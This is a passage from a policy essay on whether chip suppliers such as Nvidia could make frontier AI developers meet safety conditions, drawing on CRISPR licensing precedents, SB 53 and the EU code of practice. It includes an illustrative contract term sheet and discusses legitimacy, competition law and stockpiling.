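Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date quickly. That is true for a company trying to stay competitive, but old chips can still train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, could perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in 7.3 days under favourable conditions. At that rate, 100,000 of them would take about 12 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which California regulates a model as "frontier". A cluster that size would run less efficiently, but even at half the speed it would take less than a month.

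A stockpile also becomes more useful as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a developer's old chips could do as much after two years as nine times as many could before. Its competitors would benefit from the same methods, so it would still fall behind commercially. Once it had trained a model, it could also run a copy on a few chips, however many the training had taken. Threatening to cut off future supply therefore works well against a company that wants to keep its customers, but poorly against one already willing to take the risk.

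Barnett also warns that governments may stockpile chips if they expect restrictions. The draft treaty would let the United States and China cap world production at a level that leaves enough chips to replace old ones but not to stockpile. A private supplier could limit order sizes instead, but it would give up revenue. Nvidia would face a further obstacle in China because its merger conditions entitle customers there to hold a year's supply.

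Chinese chips further weaken the threat to withhold supply. In 2024 Belfield thought China was years, if not decades, from making advanced chips independently. Huawei's estimated 28% share of the Chinese accelerator market in 2025 is consistent with that, because its chips can sell well at home without matching Nvidia's. But a Chinese developer that can buy them has less to lose by rejecting foreign safety conditions, and its government may prefer that it reject them. The draft treaty addresses this by making China one of its two leaders, whereas Belfield expects China to stay outside, at least at first.

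A developer could avoid a condition set by Nvidia by using the in-house chips of a company such as Google. But TSMC makes most of these chips, so a condition set by TSMC or by the chip-exporting countries would still apply. States could also directly regulate every company between TSMC and the developer, so they wouldn't need flow-down clauses.

### What the Broad Institute bars

The nearest private precedent is the licensing of CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, owns important CRISPR patents. It has granted more than 200 non-exclusive gene-editing licences since 2014, according to its *Licensing gene editing systems*, but it won't license the technology for editing human embryos or other cells whose changes children would inherit.

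Its agricultural licences have three more restrictions, which its chief business officer explained in Rozen, in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*:

- Licensees can't make gene drives, which spread a new gene rapidly through a wild species. A gene drive might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but it could also disrupt an ecosystem.
- They can't create sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year.
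- They can't modify tobacco, except for research with no link to tobacco sales or to manufacture other products, such as medicines.

Monsanto, then one of the biggest seed companies, accepted these terms when it took a licence in 2016. *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) reports that Editas Medicine had already agreed not to edit human embryos or modify animal cells to grow organs for human transplants. Broad and the seed company Pioneer kept the restrictions when they began to license their patents jointly, according to the Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture*. So a supplier can make an important technology widely available and still refuse to support particular uses.

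Broad's CRISPR licences are easier to defend than a safety condition on chips would be. They ban a few uses of the tool itself, whereas a chip supplier would ask for tests of something its customer made with the chip. Broad also keeps its patent rights when it licenses CRISPR, while a chip company's patent rights in a chip end when it sells the chip.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on gene drives, planned to enforce gene-drive patents against academics who used the technique without disclosing their research plans and the safety issues. A chip supplier might similarly push AI developers to publish safety frameworks.

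Much less is known about enforcement. Guerrini and colleagues say that courts can enforce the restrictions and that a licence can include penalties, but they describe no case in which Broad used either. Licensees may have followed the rules, or Broad may have handled violations privately. Scheinerman and Sherkow (2021), in *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents*, note that patent owners have to find and pursue violations themselves, usually by suing.

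In November 2018, He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that he had used CRISPR to edit the genes of twin girls before birth, even though Broad refused to license that use. According to *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* (2021), the Chinese authorities appear to have punished him severely. Broad's licences may still have discouraged companies with more to lose, but a licence has little influence over someone who never asked for one. Chip suppliers have more control in this respect, because nobody can copy an advanced chip from a scientific paper.

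### Which promises an outsider can check

A supplier setting its own safety condition could borrow commitments from two existing sets of rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

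An outsider can easily check whether a developer has published a safety framework and a report on each new model. SB 53 requires large developers to publish both. Outside testing is almost as easy to verify, because the testers can confirm when they tested the model and how much access they had. The EU code generally asks for independent evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. SB 53 only requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

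Security is harder to judge. An auditor can inspect how a developer protects its model weights but can't prove that nobody has stolen them. Incident reporting is also hard to verify. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An outsider can check the date on a report but may never learn about an incident that a developer concealed.

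Experts who saw the same test results could disagree about whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, because that is a matter of judgement. A supplier should therefore leave that question out of its contract. Meeting the contract's condition would then prove that someone had looked for dangers, but not that the model was safe.

### A possible term sheet

To apply these terms to its next generation of chips, Nvidia would write them into its own contracts with developers and require cloud companies to do the same. The first column lists the terms, with time limits and fees chosen for illustration. The other two show which legal risk each term reduces and what it leaves unsolved.

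| Term | Legal risk it reduces | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The terms cover every developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on any company's chips, including developers in which Nvidia has invested | Claims that Nvidia is favouring its own investments or shutting out rival chips | The same terms may burden some developers more than others |
| The developer publishes a safety framework and a report on each frontier model, and has an approved laboratory test the model before release | Claims that the standard is vague or private | European law may treat testing as unrelated to the sale of a chip |
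| An independent certifier approves laboratories in several countries and tells Nvidia only whether a developer has complied | Claims that Nvidia is using the tests to learn customers' secrets | Governments may distrust the certifier or the laboratories |
| Testing fees depend on the developer's revenue | Claims that the terms keep start-ups out | Someone has to cover the shortfall |
| The developer has 30 days to correct a missed report or a late test | Claims that the penalty is disproportionate | Correction can't undo the release of a dangerous model |
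| A developer that doesn't correct a breach loses its place in the queue for new chips, but Nvidia keeps supporting its old ones | The same | China's FRAND conditions prohibit delays, and European law may too |
| An independent panel decides appeals within 45 days, and Nvidia holds the disputed chips until then | Years of uncertainty in court | The panel can't bind courts or competition authorities |
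| The terms apply only to contracts signed after Nvidia publishes them | Claims that Nvidia is breaking existing contracts | Developers may rush to order before the terms start |

The terms cover a developer's future frontier models as well as the one that crossed the threshold. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that rules should apply to companies rather than individual models, because developers now update their models almost weekly and could eventually train them continuously. Applying rules to companies would also make it harder for a developer to avoid them by redesigning a model to fall just below the threshold.

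The 30 days would be reasonable for a late report but too lenient for an untested release. A developer that released a model without testing it might have to submit the model for testing within two weeks and lose one chip delivery even if the model passed. Without such a penalty, the developer could release every model first and test it afterwards.

The appeal rule is a compromise between delivering the disputed chips and selling them to someone else. Holding them for 45 days hurts both companies, which should encourage them to settle.

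Two risks would remain however well Nvidia drafted the contract. Developers could move to AMD or Google unless those companies agreed to the same terms, and such an agreement might be illegal. A European court could also hold, as in *Hilti*, that safety is a matter for the authorities. A regulator's approval would help most with the second risk. A law requiring every supplier to use the terms would largely remove both, at least in the country that passed it.

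### Who gave the supplier this power?

A company that can refuse chips to a developer has an unelected say in who may build advanced AI. Licence restrictions on CRISPR drew the same complaint. A World Health Organization committee called them efficient but "certainly not democratic", according to Matthews, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Patents and Licensing*. Scheinerman and Sherkow add that a private restriction can disappear quickly, because the owner can change its mind. *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* raises the concern that private rules could make lawmakers feel less urgency to pass their own.

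These objections are strong when the supplier writes the standard. The Broad Institute's *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations* says its bans should reflect scientific knowledge and "societal consensus". A ban on editing human embryos to make babies nearly meets that test, since most countries with a policy on the practice prohibit it. There is no comparable agreement on how much risk an AI model may pose.

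The complaint is much weaker if the supplier only asks developers to meet a standard that a legislature has already adopted. The supplier could still add a stronger penalty. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, about the price of 33 accelerators at the $30,000 each assumed earlier. A large developer would care far more about losing its place in the queue for 100,000 of them. The supplier could also apply the standard to developers that the law doesn't cover or that declined a voluntary code, as Meta declined the EU's in 2025.

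That greater force is also a reason for caution, because California's legislature chose the $1 million limit and a supplier that added a penalty worth billions would override that choice. A public authority should therefore approve the penalty as well as the standard. The supplier could also let its condition expire after a few years. Guerrini and colleagues saw patent expiry as an advantage, because a private restriction that expires gives lawmakers time to act without becoming permanent.

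### Lost sales and new substitutes

Suppliers might lose money by setting conditions. Guerrini and colleagues observe that ethical restrictions make a licence less valuable and that licensees usually get a discount for accepting them. A chip supplier faces less of this risk during a shortage, because another buyer will take any chips that a developer rejects.

The cost to a developer may also be small. An order of 100,000 accelerators would cost about $3 billion at the assumed price, so even a $10 million testing programme would add only 0.3%. A developer would probably worry more about delay, so it is more important for tests to be quick than cheap. If testing delayed each release by a month, and a competitor using Google's chips had no such delay, the developer might well switch to Google's chips.

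American export controls seem to have made China invest even more in its own chips, and Ball expects that China will eventually have an independent chip industry and the controls will stop working. Ball adds that controls tend to spread. In about two years, the American controls grew from a narrow set of limits on China into a plan to license chips worldwide, because each restriction led to new workarounds.

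Belfield replies that the existing controls already give China this incentive, and that a Secure Chips Agreement would at least offer a way to regain access. This is partly persuasive, because a buyer has more reason to develop its own chips if it can never buy foreign ones than if it can buy them by passing a test. But buyers have to believe that the test won't change, and Washington's frequent changes to its chip rules give them reason to doubt it. A module that lets a foreign authority slow down chips already in use would probably push even friendly countries towards alternatives.

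Ball's point that restrictions spread also applies to safety conditions. Nvidia would soon have to extend them to resellers, rented chips and front companies, as the US government did with its own restrictions. Each extension would affect more customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

### What a chip can tell you about a model

Ball concludes that compute governance, the regulation of AI through its hardware, "simply is not suitable" as a broad system for governing frontier AI within a country. A chip's activity can reveal that someone is training a large model, but not whether the model will deceive its users or help someone make a weapon. Ball also argues that hardware built to detect malicious uses would be a government-mandated security weakness and might let the government watch everyone's computing.

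Ball is writing about hardware controls imposed by governments, not a supplier's contract terms. Under the term sheet, a laboratory tests the model, so the chip doesn't have to assess anything. Withholding chips is only the penalty. Ball accepts one similar exchange, in which the government would relax its permit rules for large data centres that agreed to strict cybersecurity. Ball's criticism is much more damaging to Gomes's module, which has to monitor the chips themselves.

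Ball's own plan also relies on independent certifiers. The government would authorise several private bodies to check developers' safety practices, and developers that took part would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This has an important advantage over a supply condition, because a developer that stays out loses only that protection and can continue its work. But because only legal protection is at stake, the plan might not attract a reckless developer that thinks little about lawsuits. Both schemes could use the same certifiers, and a government could try Ball's milder incentive first.

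### Keeping the supply chain narrow

Any plan to use chips as leverage works best when few companies make them. Barnett calls the concentration of the supply chain a "governance asset" that governments should preserve, partly by limiting exports of chipmaking equipment. Barnett would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies, whose data centres are easier to monitor.

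Competition authorities want nearly the opposite. They see a market with one dominant seller as a source of high prices and weak innovation, and the French investigation of Nvidia could make it easier for customers to use other companies' chips. The authorities would find Barnett's advice on small buyers particularly hard to accept, because it would make start-ups depend on cloud companies that back or build competing models.

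The conflict is less serious when states set the condition. A condition set by Nvidia alone would weaken with every customer that AMD won, whereas the Secure Chips Agreement depends on how many countries can make advanced chips. Ten competing chip designers would barely weaken it if they all used factories in member countries, and even a second maker of EUV machines would be manageable if it were in Japan. A government that wanted both competition and safety conditions could therefore encourage new suppliers in member countries while restricting exports of the equipment that other countries would need to develop their own.
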